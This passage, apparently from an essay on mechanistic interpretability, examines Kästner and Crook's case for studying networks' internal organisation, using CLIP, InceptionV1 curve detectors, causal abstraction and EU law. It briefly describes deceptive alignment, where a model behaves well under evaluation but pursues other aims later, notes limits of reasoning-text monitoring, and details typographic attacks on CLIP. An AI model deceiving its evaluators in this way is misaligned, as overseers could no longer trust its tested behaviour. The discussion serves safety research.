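Even a complete record of a network's inputs and outputs therefore does not determine its mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. "Half the sum plus half the distance" is behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to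 B.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to do. An engineer who wants the network to ignore x₂ can delete the unit in A, and A will then always return x₁. After the same deletion in B, x₂ still affects the output whenever it is the larger number, so she would have to change other parts too. Someone who only wants to predict the intact network's output gains nothing from knowing the mechanism, since she already knows that the network returns the larger number.

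This limits how far the example supports Kästner and Crook, who want mechanistic explanations partly to predict how systems will respond to new inputs. The example has no new inputs, because we already know the function's output for every input. People who use a large network know its outputs only for the inputs they have tried, and networks that agree on all of those may differ on others. The example can't show whether knowing the mechanism would help predict a network's outputs on untried inputs.

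### When the global question is easier

One might expect global questions to be harder to answer than local ones, since they cover every input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, show that this depends on the question and on the kind of model. They consider classifiers with n inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output of 0 or 1. A set S of inputs is a *local sufficient reason* for the decision on x if fixing those inputs at their values in x guarantees the same output, whatever the other inputs are:

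f(x_S, z_{S̄}) = f(x) for all z

Here S̄ denotes the inputs outside S. The set S is a *global sufficient reason* if this condition holds for every x. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. For the input (1, 1), either one alone is a local sufficient reason. The only global sufficient reason is the set of both inputs, because neither alone is enough for (0, 0).

Bassan and colleagues compare five questions. An input is *necessary* for a decision if it belongs to every sufficient reason or, equivalently, if changing it alone would change the output. It is *redundant* if removing it from any sufficient reason leaves that reason sufficient. In the table, "easy" means that a known method can answer the question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no such method is known, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

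| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Both easy | Global harder | Both equally hard |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | Local harder | Global harder | Local harder |
| If we fix these inputs, how often does the output stay the same? | Both easy | Both equally hard | Both equally hard |
| Is this input redundant? | Local harder | Both equally hard | Local harder |
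| Is this input necessary? | Both easy | Both easy | Global harder |

The results for decision trees hold for a somewhat larger class of models. All the differences depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

As one might expect, linear classifiers are easier to explain locally than globally. For a single decision, multiplying each input by its weight gives that input's exact contribution, so it is easy to pick out the few inputs that determine the decision. A global sufficient reason has to work for every combination of inputs. Checking this is as hard as showing that no selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given total, which is a well-known hard problem.

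In decision trees and neural networks, a small sufficient reason is harder to find locally than globally. We can look for one by starting with all the inputs and dropping them one by one, as long as the rest remain sufficient. For a single decision, the result depends on the order in which we drop them. With n inputs, there can be on the order of 2ⁿ/√n different results, and finding the smallest may mean searching through a great many of them. Globally, the order makes no difference. Bassan and colleagues prove that the inputs shared by any two global sufficient reasons are themselves a global sufficient reason (unless the output never changes), so there is only one set from which we can't drop anything. For a network, finding that set takes a number of checks proportional to the number of inputs. Each check is itself a hard problem, but programs for verifying neural networks can attempt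 it.

This doesn't mean that a network is easier to understand as a whole than in a single case. An input belongs to the smallest global sufficient reason exactly when changing it alone would change the output in some case. The set therefore only lists the inputs that can ever affect the output. For the loan rule it would contain income, debt and years at the address, which is less than a partial dependence plot shows. For an image classifier it might well contain every pixel. The results also concern the worst case within each class of models, and they measure how hard the task is for a computer, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a person. Finally, the answers depend only on the function, so they are the same for two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms.

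### What "holistic" does and does not require

Kästner and Crook use "holistic" to direct attention to how a system's organisation produces its behaviour, and they say that this need not conflict with reductionist methods. In discussions of scientific method, the word often stands for the view that a complex whole cannot be understood through its parts, but they reject that meaning, which would rule out reaching a holistic explanation by taking a network apart. The account of network B is holistic in their sense, although we arrived at it by splitting B into a part that computes the sum and a part that computes the distance. Larger networks may be much harder to split up, and some researchers prefer to work from the top down, starting with representations spread across many neurons. Kästner and Crook count this approach as mechanistic interpretability too.

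An explanation can also be mechanistic without being holistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to give a continuous chain of causes from input to output, but they let the researcher choose the set of inputs it has to cover. That set could be a single prompt, as in an attribution graph, which shows the internal features that led a language model to one output. By contrast, the account of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 applies to any image. It involves about 50,000 parameters in five early layers, but leaves out everything the network does with the curves afterwards.

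| Explanation | Inputs covered | Internal parts described |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | One | None |
| Partial dependence plot | All | None |
| Attribution graph | One | Some |
| Account of the curve detectors | All | Some |
| Formula for network A, step by step | All | All |

Only the last of these is holistic, and it concerns a network with a single ReLU. For larger networks, one has to decide how much detail "the entire functional structure" includes. Kästner and Crook don't demand an account of every parameter, and they think fairly abstract descriptions will sometimes be enough, so "entire" seems to refer to breadth rather than detail. An account of the heart may likewise be complete without mentioning individual cells, but not if it omits a chamber. Kästner and Crook offer no general test of when a description is detailed enough, because they think this depends on what society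 needs the explanation for.

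## The argument that complex networks need more than case-specific explanation

Most researchers in explainable AI develop separate explanation methods and match them to the situations in which people need explanations. Kästner and Crook call this the divide-and-conquer strategy. They don't set out their case against relying on it as a list of premises, but it comes to this:

1. To use a complex AI system safely where mistakes are costly, people have to anticipate how it will behave on new inputs.
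2. Testing cannot cover all the possible inputs.
3. Case-specific explanations, singly or together, do not tell people how the system will behave on new inputs.
4. Knowledge of the system's functional organisation does.
5. Coordinated mechanistic research can supply that knowledge.

If all five are true, mechanistic research can contribute something to safety that testing and case-specific explanations can't. Kästner and Crook make the stronger claim that mechanistic research is necessary for safety, which also depends on there being no other route to it, such as using simpler models.

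### Reliance without explanation

The best-known objection to the first premise comes from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Good evidence that it worked was enough. *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a doctor can likewise be justified in trusting an AI system if the process behind its results is reliable. She can learn this from validation studies and the system's record in use, without knowing how it reaches any result.

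Kästner and Crook agree that testing is one way to make a system safe, but reply that it doesn't show what will happen on new inputs. The history of aspirin gives some support to both sides. Around 1980, studies linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections, so decades of successful use had not shown that it was safe for everyone. However, researchers found the link by comparing sick children with others, and doctors could act on it without knowing the mechanism. People may also deliberately construct inputs to make a neural network fail, a danger that aspirin doesn't face.

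Another option is to monitor the system while it runs. An operator who can stop it in time, or reverse its decisions, doesn't have to anticipate every failure. Language models make this easier because many write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can check that text for signs of trouble. But the text covers only one output at a time and may not match what the network computes. Developers also can't count on it staying useful from one model to the next. Monitoring helps little when the harm is immediate, as in Kästner and Crook's example of a system that scans for weapons at an airport, where even one miss may be unacceptable.

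### What a million tests can establish

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of inputs, and we test it on n inputs drawn at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system passes a million tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than about three times in a million, a result statisticians call the rule of three. That rate would be excellent for most purposes, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day.

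The bound only holds if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose one in a thousand inputs in use is of a kind that never occurs in the tests. The system might fail on all of these, so the bound rises from three in a million to about one in a thousand, and further tests of the old kind won't bring it down. Testing every input is impossible, because there are more than 10^362,000 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours.

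Defenders of testing can reply that nearly all of those images are meaningless noise. Good testers look for weak spots and employ people to attack the system (red-teaming) rather than drawing inputs at random. Once a tester has thought of a suspicious kind of input, a few thousand trials may be enough to estimate how often the system fails on it. This is a strong reply, but it depends on someone thinking of the right kind of input.

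It also assumes that behaviour in tests is a fair sample of behaviour in use. Barez and colleagues argue that red-teaming and similar measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training or evaluation but has different aims that it would pursue later. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that relying on outward behaviour to detect deceit is like trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

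### The label on the apple

Kästner and Crook's main example of a failure that testing did not reveal comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two on images from the internet and their accompanying text, so that an image and its text would receive similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate labels, and CLIP picks the one whose vector is most similar to the photograph's.

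Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied neurons near the output of the image network. They generated images to activate each neuron strongly and looked at which existing images did the same. Many neurons each responded to one subject in very different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

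These findings made them wonder whether handwriting alone could mislead CLIP, so they put false labels on ordinary objects. CLIP often classified the objects by their labels. Kästner and Crook describe an apple that CLIP misclassifies as a phone. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that the label in OpenAI's published photograph read "iPod".

Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed by printing a piece of text in eight places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The text changed about 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if CLIP's first choice became the intended class. Without the text, CLIP classified 74.2 per cent of the photographs correctly.

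| Text added | Intended class | How the researchers found the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | From neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | By trying out class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | From neurons | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | From neurons | 36.4% |

According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing could not have foreseen this behaviour, whereas knowing about the neurons made it easy to explain and predict. The published account partly supports them, since it presents the attack as a hypothesis that the researchers drew from the neurons and then tested. The most convincing evidence is the words "trash" and "meow" and the dollar signs, because none of them names the intended class. The researchers chose them after looking at what particular neurons responded to.

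However, the article's notes on who did what make it less clear that anyone had to look inside the network. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images, but it is unclear from the notes whether that discovery came from the neurons. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, had also tested directly how well CLIP could read. In one test, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's vectors for pictures of sentences reached 80.5 per cent accuracy. A tester who knew that CLIP could read might well have thought of putting a label on an apple. The researchers found "shark", "pizza" and "iPod" by searching through class names, which required no knowledge of neurons.

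The neurons also did not show what CLIP would do when the label and the object disagreed. CLIP could have a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$" whether an attack worked on 5 per cent of photographs or 95 per cent. The internal finding did predict that writing might mislead CLIP, and it indicated which words to try, but the researchers still had to run the attacks to learn how serious the problem was.

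### Putting case-specific explanations together

A saliency map might have highlighted the label on the apple. Kästner and Crook object that this would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. That seems right, but a user could still have learned from the map that labels can mislead CLIP. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME's explanations also helped crowd workers pick the classifier that did better on new web pages. So case-specific explanations sometimes help people predict behaviour on new inputs, and Kästner and Crook are too sweeping when they say LIME and counterfactuals do not allow this.

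In both examples, though, people have to work out for themselves how the explanation applies to other inputs. The crowd workers could see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but that information wasn't in the explanations. Users also can't get an explanation for an input they don't have, so someone who never photographs a labelled object will never see a map with a highlighted label. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that, in flexible classes of models, SHAP and some other attributions may be no better than guessing for predicting the effect of even small changes to the same input.

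Collecting more explanations would cover more inputs, but Kästner and Crook think much of the information would remain unconnected. They compare explanation methods to instruments in the life sciences. An EEG, for example, measures electrical potentials but can't show the structure of the brain. Researchers can explain the whole only by using several instruments together to test a hypothesis and rule out alternatives.

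This may seem to make the premise true by definition. Kästner and Crook say that mechanistic research can use the same methods as the rest of explainable AI and differs in how it coordinates them. A critic could therefore object that any set of explanations that added up to an account of the whole would count as mechanistic research. But part of the premise still holds, because methods that only record outputs can't reveal the mechanism, however well researchers coordinate them. The example of the two networks that return the larger number showed this. Whether knowing the mechanism helps researchers predict anything is a separate question.

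### From internal organisation to prediction and control

The strongest evidence from CLIP that looking inside a network helps concerns harmful associations. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responded to images of words such as "terrorism" and "attack", but also to "Islam" and "Muslim". This suggested what to test for, and they then compared the image network's vectors for different written words. For "terrorist", the most similar word that didn't contain "terror" was "Muslims". They call such neurons a warning sign, but note that a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* argues that many biased behaviours are hard to anticipate, and that tools for looking inside networks may help people find them early.

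But the neurons didn't account for everything CLIP could do. When the researchers ran their own photographs through it, they noticed that it could often recognise San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and the city didn't seem to break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city" either. Anyone who had inferred CLIP's abilities from the list of neurons would have missed this one. Kästner and Crook could answer that they want an account of the entire functional structure, which a list of neurons isn't. That is fair, but it makes their claim about prediction hard to test until someone has such an account for a network like CLIP.

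Later work on the same failure provides evidence about control. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five CLIP models that use transformers to process images. They ranked each model's attention heads by how much of their attention went to text in an image, then switched them off one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. They left a head off if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads, and accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading text rose by 17 to 22 percentage points. In a model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text reduced accuracy by up to 22 points, and the method recovered up to 19.

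This intervention is precise and requires no retraining. But the researchers used images with misleading text to choose the heads, so they needed to know about the failure before they could locate its mechanism. They compared their method with Defense-Prefix, which trains an addition to the text input without locating anything inside the image network. Defense-Prefix did worse on two of the three sets of real attacks but much better on the third, where its accuracy was 83 per cent against 61 for their method. Hufe and colleagues caution that their defence may do less for systems that combine CLIP with a language model, since those often use parts of CLIP's output that the defence leaves unchanged.

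The failure still occurs. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading labels reduced accuracy by an average of 26 per cent.

Critics also worry that understanding a network's internals won't let us predict its effects on society. Suppose all the lenders in a city adopt the loan rule from the earlier example. Every lender now rejects the same people, and some applicants learn about the income threshold and wait for a pay rise before they apply. The rule hasn't changed, and studying it wouldn't reveal these effects. Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic research can't predict everything a model will do to the world around it, but they reply that it still yields more general insights than the divide-and-conquer strategy and may let people correct a system after its release. That reply is reasonable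 if the problem comes from how the network handles unusual inputs, but in the lending example it would be more useful to study the credit market.

### Cost, delay and simpler models

Mechanistic research takes a great deal of time, money and expertise, and critics doubt that it can keep up with the release of new models. Kästner and Crook reply that the effort may be worthwhile if there is no other way to use AI safely where the stakes are high. They also see an advantage in the slowness, because requiring some degree of mechanistic explanation before introducing technologies that are hard to reverse would give democratic institutions time to react.

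Amodei wants the research to go faster, but he opposes such a requirement for now because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He would bet that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, but fears that AI is advancing too quickly to allow that much time. Barez and colleagues are more guarded, and consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. So the claim that mechanistic research can supply the necessary knowledge is partly a forecast.

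Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes to avoid the problem by using models that people can read from the start. Kästner and Crook quote her complaint that explanations of black boxes don't contain enough detail to show what the models are doing, but Rudin concludes that people shouldn't use black boxes for high-stakes decisions at all. In one example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts.

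For data in tables, such as loan records, Rudin's proposal is a serious alternative to mechanistic research. If a bank can get the same accuracy from a rule that its staff can read, it doesn't need to study a network's mechanisms. The proposal is less helpful for images and text, where readable models perform far worse than large networks. There the choice is often between an opaque system and no system, though for some uses having no system may be right. Kästner and Crook also suggest that the two approaches could be combined, since researchers who understand a network's learned structure may be able to rebuild it as a transparent model.

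### When a network is complex enough

Kästner and Crook's argument applies to "sufficiently complex" systems, but they don't say where the threshold lies. The number of parameters is not a good measure. Under Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, attributions can fail for a network with a handful of neurons but are reliable for very large linear models. Curve detection in InceptionV1 involves over 50,000 parameters, but the researchers who studied it say these implement a simple algorithm that can be described in a few sentences.

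What a network has learned seems to matter more than its size. Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to both pictures and words in CLIP models of several sizes, and they say their attacks work only on models with such neurons. A much larger image classifier that had never learned to read would not mistake an apple for an iPod because of a note reading "iPod". Size still matters indirectly, because a larger network can learn more abilities of this kind, which leaves the people responsible for it with more to find out.

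The threshold must also depend on how people use the system. An airport that used CLIP to look for weapons might need a mechanistic study of it, but a person sorting holiday photographs would not. One could therefore call a network sufficiently complex for a given use if its behaviour may change in ways that tests don't reveal and that would matter for that use. This fits Kästner and Crook's view that opacity is relative to a person's goals. However, it doesn't make it easy to decide when mechanistic research is worth the effort, because part of the purpose of the research is to find out whether such changes are possible.

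### What European law asks for

Kästner and Crook also appeal to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and intervene in its operation. Kästner and Crook argue that a detailed understanding of the system's functional organisation is crucial for such oversight.

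The article doesn't mention functional organisation, though. An overseer could know from tests that written labels mislead a scanner without knowing why. The same provision mentions a stop button for intervening, which people can use without understanding the mechanism. Kästner and Crook's reading is more persuasive for limitations that tests haven't yet revealed, since an overseer can't watch for a weakness that nobody knows about.

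Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a case-specific explanation. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), it covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A person can ask for an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

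Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed many of them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, which includes credit scoring (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The original proposal, as worded in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. This suggests that Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But Section 1 defines which systems count as high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on the new right before December 2027.

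European data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified in February 2025. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as poor. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company invokes trade secrets, an authority or court must weigh the interests on both sides.

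Under the judgment, handing over a complex mathematical formula would not be enough to explain a decision. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough, and a counterfactual explanation does this. So a company could satisfy the Court with a method that treats its model as a black box, while a full account of the model's internals might fail because the customer couldn't follow it. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments as a case where the legal duty to explain decisions prevents lenders from using opaque models. In the European Union, at least, case-specific explanations may remove some of that obstacle.

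### What Kästner and Crook concede

Kästner and Crook regard case-specific and mechanistic approaches as complementary. They accept that mechanistic research requires more resources and may be justified only where the stakes are high. They also expect each approach to help the other. Mechanistic researchers can use existing explanation methods as tools, much as researchers studying CLIP combined several ways of looking at the same neurons. Their findings may in turn show which internal elements other methods should report, or which method suits a given situation.

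This concession is easier to reconcile with some of their statements than with others. It doesn't affect their claim that case-specific methods will never adequately explain a sufficiently complex system as a whole. But it means that how much mechanistic research anyone needs depends, as they put it, on the question, the people who ask it and what those people want from the system. They allow that the network's overall organisation may not be relevant for some uses.

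## Mechanistic interpretability as a coordinated research programme

The fifth premise in the argument is that coordinated mechanistic research can show how a network is organised. For Kästner and Crook, what distinguishes this research is how it coordinates its methods, not a new method of explanation. A customer may need a saliency map only to answer her question. In a research programme, the same map is evidence for or against a hypothesis about the network, which other researchers then test by other means, using shared concepts and standards. Kästner and Crook take this approach from the life sciences. Nobody designed a network's learned structure, so they think researchers should investigate a sufficiently complex network as they would an organism.

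### Mechanisms in the philosophy of biology

Biologists often explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism that produces it. The heart pumps blood, for example, because its chambers contract in a certain order while its valves stop blood from flowing back. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026), the philosophers Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) identify a mechanism by its entities, its activities and the conditions under which it starts and finishes. In the heart, the entities include the chambers and valves, and the activities include contracting, opening and closing. The organisation of the parts also matters, because the same parts connected differently would not pump blood.

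Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), describe how scientists find mechanisms. Two of the activities that Kästner and Crook adopt come from this book, and the third comes from later work by Bechtel and Abrahamsen:

- **Decomposition** means breaking down what a system does into simpler functions. Pumping requires filling, squeezing and preventing backflow.
- **Localisation** means assigning each function to a part of the system, such as backflow prevention to the valves.
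- **Recomposition** means putting the parts together again, in a model or a working copy, to see whether they produce the original behaviour.

Scientists go back and forth between these activities. If no part seems to carry out a proposed function, they may have divided up the behaviour wrongly. Each part can also have a mechanism of its own, so the process can continue at a lower level. Rabiza notes that the process usually stops at parts that people in the field no longer find puzzling. For a neural network, that might be multiplying an input by a weight.

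In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares an unexplained network to computer code in which nobody knows what the variables stand for. He proposes working out what the neurons mean and then reading the weights that connect them. The study of curve detectors carries out this plan for one small part of InceptionV1, the image classifier described earlier.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

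The researchers first generated, for each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons into families. Some responded to Gabor filters, which are patterns of light and dark stripes at a particular angle, and others to colour contrasts, lines or curves. In the fifth layer, called 3b, they found ten neurons that each seemed to respond to curves at a different angle. Nobody had trained InceptionV1 to detect curves, only to sort photographs into categories.

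In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then tested whether these neurons really detect curves. They looked most closely at neuron 3b:379. The images they generated for it always showed curves, even when they rewarded variety. However, many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, they multiplied the activations in the layer below by the weights leading to 3b:379. Before the ReLU, a neuron is a linear function of the layer below, so these products give the exact contribution of each earlier neuron. These contributions came from the curved edges in the photographs. Attribution was reliable here because they applied it to a single linear step, not the whole network.

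Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded, into curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images without a curve. The images that produced strong responses were nearly all curves. But strong responses are rare, and when the researchers weighted every response by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the total. They explained the rest as labelling errors and noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. The attributions revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, though a sceptic could point out that the researchers turned to it after the blind labels had given a less tidy result.

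### Ruling out other explanations

Kästner and Crook describe a rival hypothesis that photographs alone couldn't rule out, on which the neurons respond to a limited set of curved objects, such as wheels and cups, instead of curves in general. The researchers therefore drew artificial curves and varied their angle, radius, colour and fill. A plain drawing could activate a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and fill made little difference, which is hard to explain if the neurons respond only to certain objects.

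The neurons also responded weakly to straight edges, which suggested that they might respond to any shape that points in the right direction. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line ran along its preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle as a whole came closest to that curve. They then rounded the corner in several steps, and the response grew with each step. They also rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons. As its response faded, the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

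These experiments support the label "curve detector", but they also show that it is incomplete. Barely visible changes in a curve sometimes altered a neuron's response by several standard deviations. All the curve detectors respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve, and the researchers had several possible explanations for this but did not favour any of them. The ten neurons also leave gaps between the angles they cover. Neurons that respond to curves in two directions partly fill these gaps, and later work with sparse autoencoders found further curve detectors that were not visible in single neurons.

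One neuron in the next layer appeared to detect curves at three unrelated angles, until the researchers saw that it responded to the tops of cups and pans viewed from the side. They decided it was better described as a detector of tilted circles, and cited it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. Having several people and several kinds of evidence helps with such decisions, which is one reason Kästner and Crook insist on shared standards.

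### From pixels to curves, and a copy made by hand

The researchers followed the connections backwards to find out how the network builds its curve detectors. Olah and colleagues show the weights from a simpler curve detector in the layer below to one of the ten neurons. The network combines the earlier detector's responses over a five-by-five grid of positions, so there are 25 weights. The large positive weights form a curve, and the others are negative or close to zero. The later neuron therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Earlier detectors for curves facing the opposite way have negative weights at the same positions, so they reduce the later neuron's activity.

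The researchers traced the circuit back to the pixels in this way. Across the five layers, Gabor filters combine into rough lines, which combine into clearer lines and small curves, and these combine into the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but many of them do the same thing at different angles, so someone who understands the circuit for one angle largely understands it for the others. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in his Alignment Newsletter, estimates that this symmetry reduces what people have to understand by a factor of about 50.

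The researchers call such repeated patterns motifs, a term from systems biology. Kästner and Crook use this example to answer critics who fear that we lack the concepts to describe what networks do. Scientists regularly borrow or invent concepts, and the same team had to invent one for an unexpected kind of neuron in an image classifier, which responds to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

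Finally, the researchers built a copy. According to Shah, one of them set its weights by hand without looking at those of the original network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed both networks the same artificial curves and found that the handmade neurons approximate the originals across a range of radii and angles. Olah and colleagues say that the handmade weights "significantly mimic the original curve detectors". Neither statement quantifies the agreement. Shah also reports that the copy, unlike the original, did not work well across different colours and textures. The researchers had therefore captured how the network detects the shape of a curve, but not everything it uses to detect curves in ordinary photographs.

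The explanation covers a small part of InceptionV1. Rabiza points out that the network has 22 layers and between five and six million parameters, of which the curve circuit contains about 1 per cent. Even within this circuit, Olah and colleagues did not know what many of the smaller weights were for. They had expected to understand the ten neurons in a week, but it took months. They add that the basic function of a family of neurons is usually clear within seconds, and that they spent most of the time confirming and refining their first impression.

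### Rebuilding as a severe test

Kästner and Crook consider the handmade copy a severe test of the researchers' account, a term from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and very probably would not have agreed so well if it were false. A horoscope that predicts "a change in your life" does not pass a severe test when a change occurs, because it would have seemed right almost whatever happened.

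If the researchers had misunderstood how lines combine into curves, their weights would probably have produced neurons that responded to something else. The copy's success is therefore strong evidence that their algorithm can detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses it. Networks A and B in the earlier example both return the larger of two numbers, so someone who wrongly believed that B worked like A could have built A by hand, compared its outputs with B's and found that they matched perfectly.

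To learn which algorithm InceptionV1 uses, we need evidence from its own weights, such as the positive weights that lie along a curve. The researchers had this evidence before they built the copy, which then showed that the algorithm can produce most of the behaviour.

Kästner and Crook also suggest that severe tests of this kind distinguish mechanistic research from the divide-and-conquer strategy. This is true only of claims about internal structure, because a counterfactual explanation can also be severely tested by running the model.

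### Causal abstraction: testing the intermediate steps

A test that compares only outputs can't distinguish A from B, so researchers also need to test what happens between input and output. One way is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed and which Kästner and Crook call particularly promising. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm and specifies which part of the network holds each of its intermediate results. She then copies the state of one of those parts from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

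Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then returns S + z, and the researcher thinks that a certain group of neurons holds S. She takes two inputs:

- For (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6.
- For (4, 7, 9), S is 11 and the output is 20.

She runs the network on (4, 7, 9) and records the activations of the group. Then she runs it on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones. If the group holds S, the network should now compute 11 + 3 and return 14, which is not the correct answer for either input. Other hypotheses about the group predict other outputs:

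| What the group holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y + z | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| x + y + z | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

The last row shows the advantage over probing. If a classifier could read x + y from these neurons but the network never used that sum, the swap would leave the output at 6.

A single swap can mislead. If the second input had been (4, 5, 6), the network would have returned 12 both if the group held x + y and if it held y + z. Researchers therefore repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. For a base input b and a source input s, let N(b, s) be the network's output after the swap and A(b, s) the output that the algorithm predicts. With n pairs, the score is

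accuracy = (1/n) Σ [N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

where the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If they agree for every pair and every intermediate result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the detail, but its steps respond to interventions in the same way as the corresponding parts of the network. The intermediate result doesn't need its own neurons, because later versions of the method can look for it in a direction that runs across many neurons.

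Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm, so the researcher must already have an algorithm in mind and some idea of where to look for it. The method therefore works better as part of a programme than alone. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the algorithm is the only correct one, since different algorithms can pass for the same network.

### How far the comparison with biology holds

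Critics of the comparison point out that after decades of effort, neuroscientists still have no comprehensive account of how the brain works. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are much easier to study. Researchers know the architecture, the training data and every weight, and they can intervene exactly as they choose. They can also design networks that are easier to explain. The curve study shows how much this helps, because no neuroscientist could rebuild part of a monkey's visual cortex by setting each connection by hand, but it also shows that complete access doesn't make the work quick.

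Some philosophers would deny that a neural network is a mechanism. On a strict view, a mechanistic explanation has to include every causally relevant part. A network is a mathematical description, and the computer that runs it multiplies matrices on chips that contain no neurons. Rabiza answers that an account of a network is a "mechanism sketch", which describes the functions that the hardware must perform and leaves out the physical details. This seems good enough for explaining a network's behaviour. Deleting a unit changes the output in the same way whichever chip the network runs on, so an engineer rarely needs to know what happened in the transistors.

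### What counts as mechanistic

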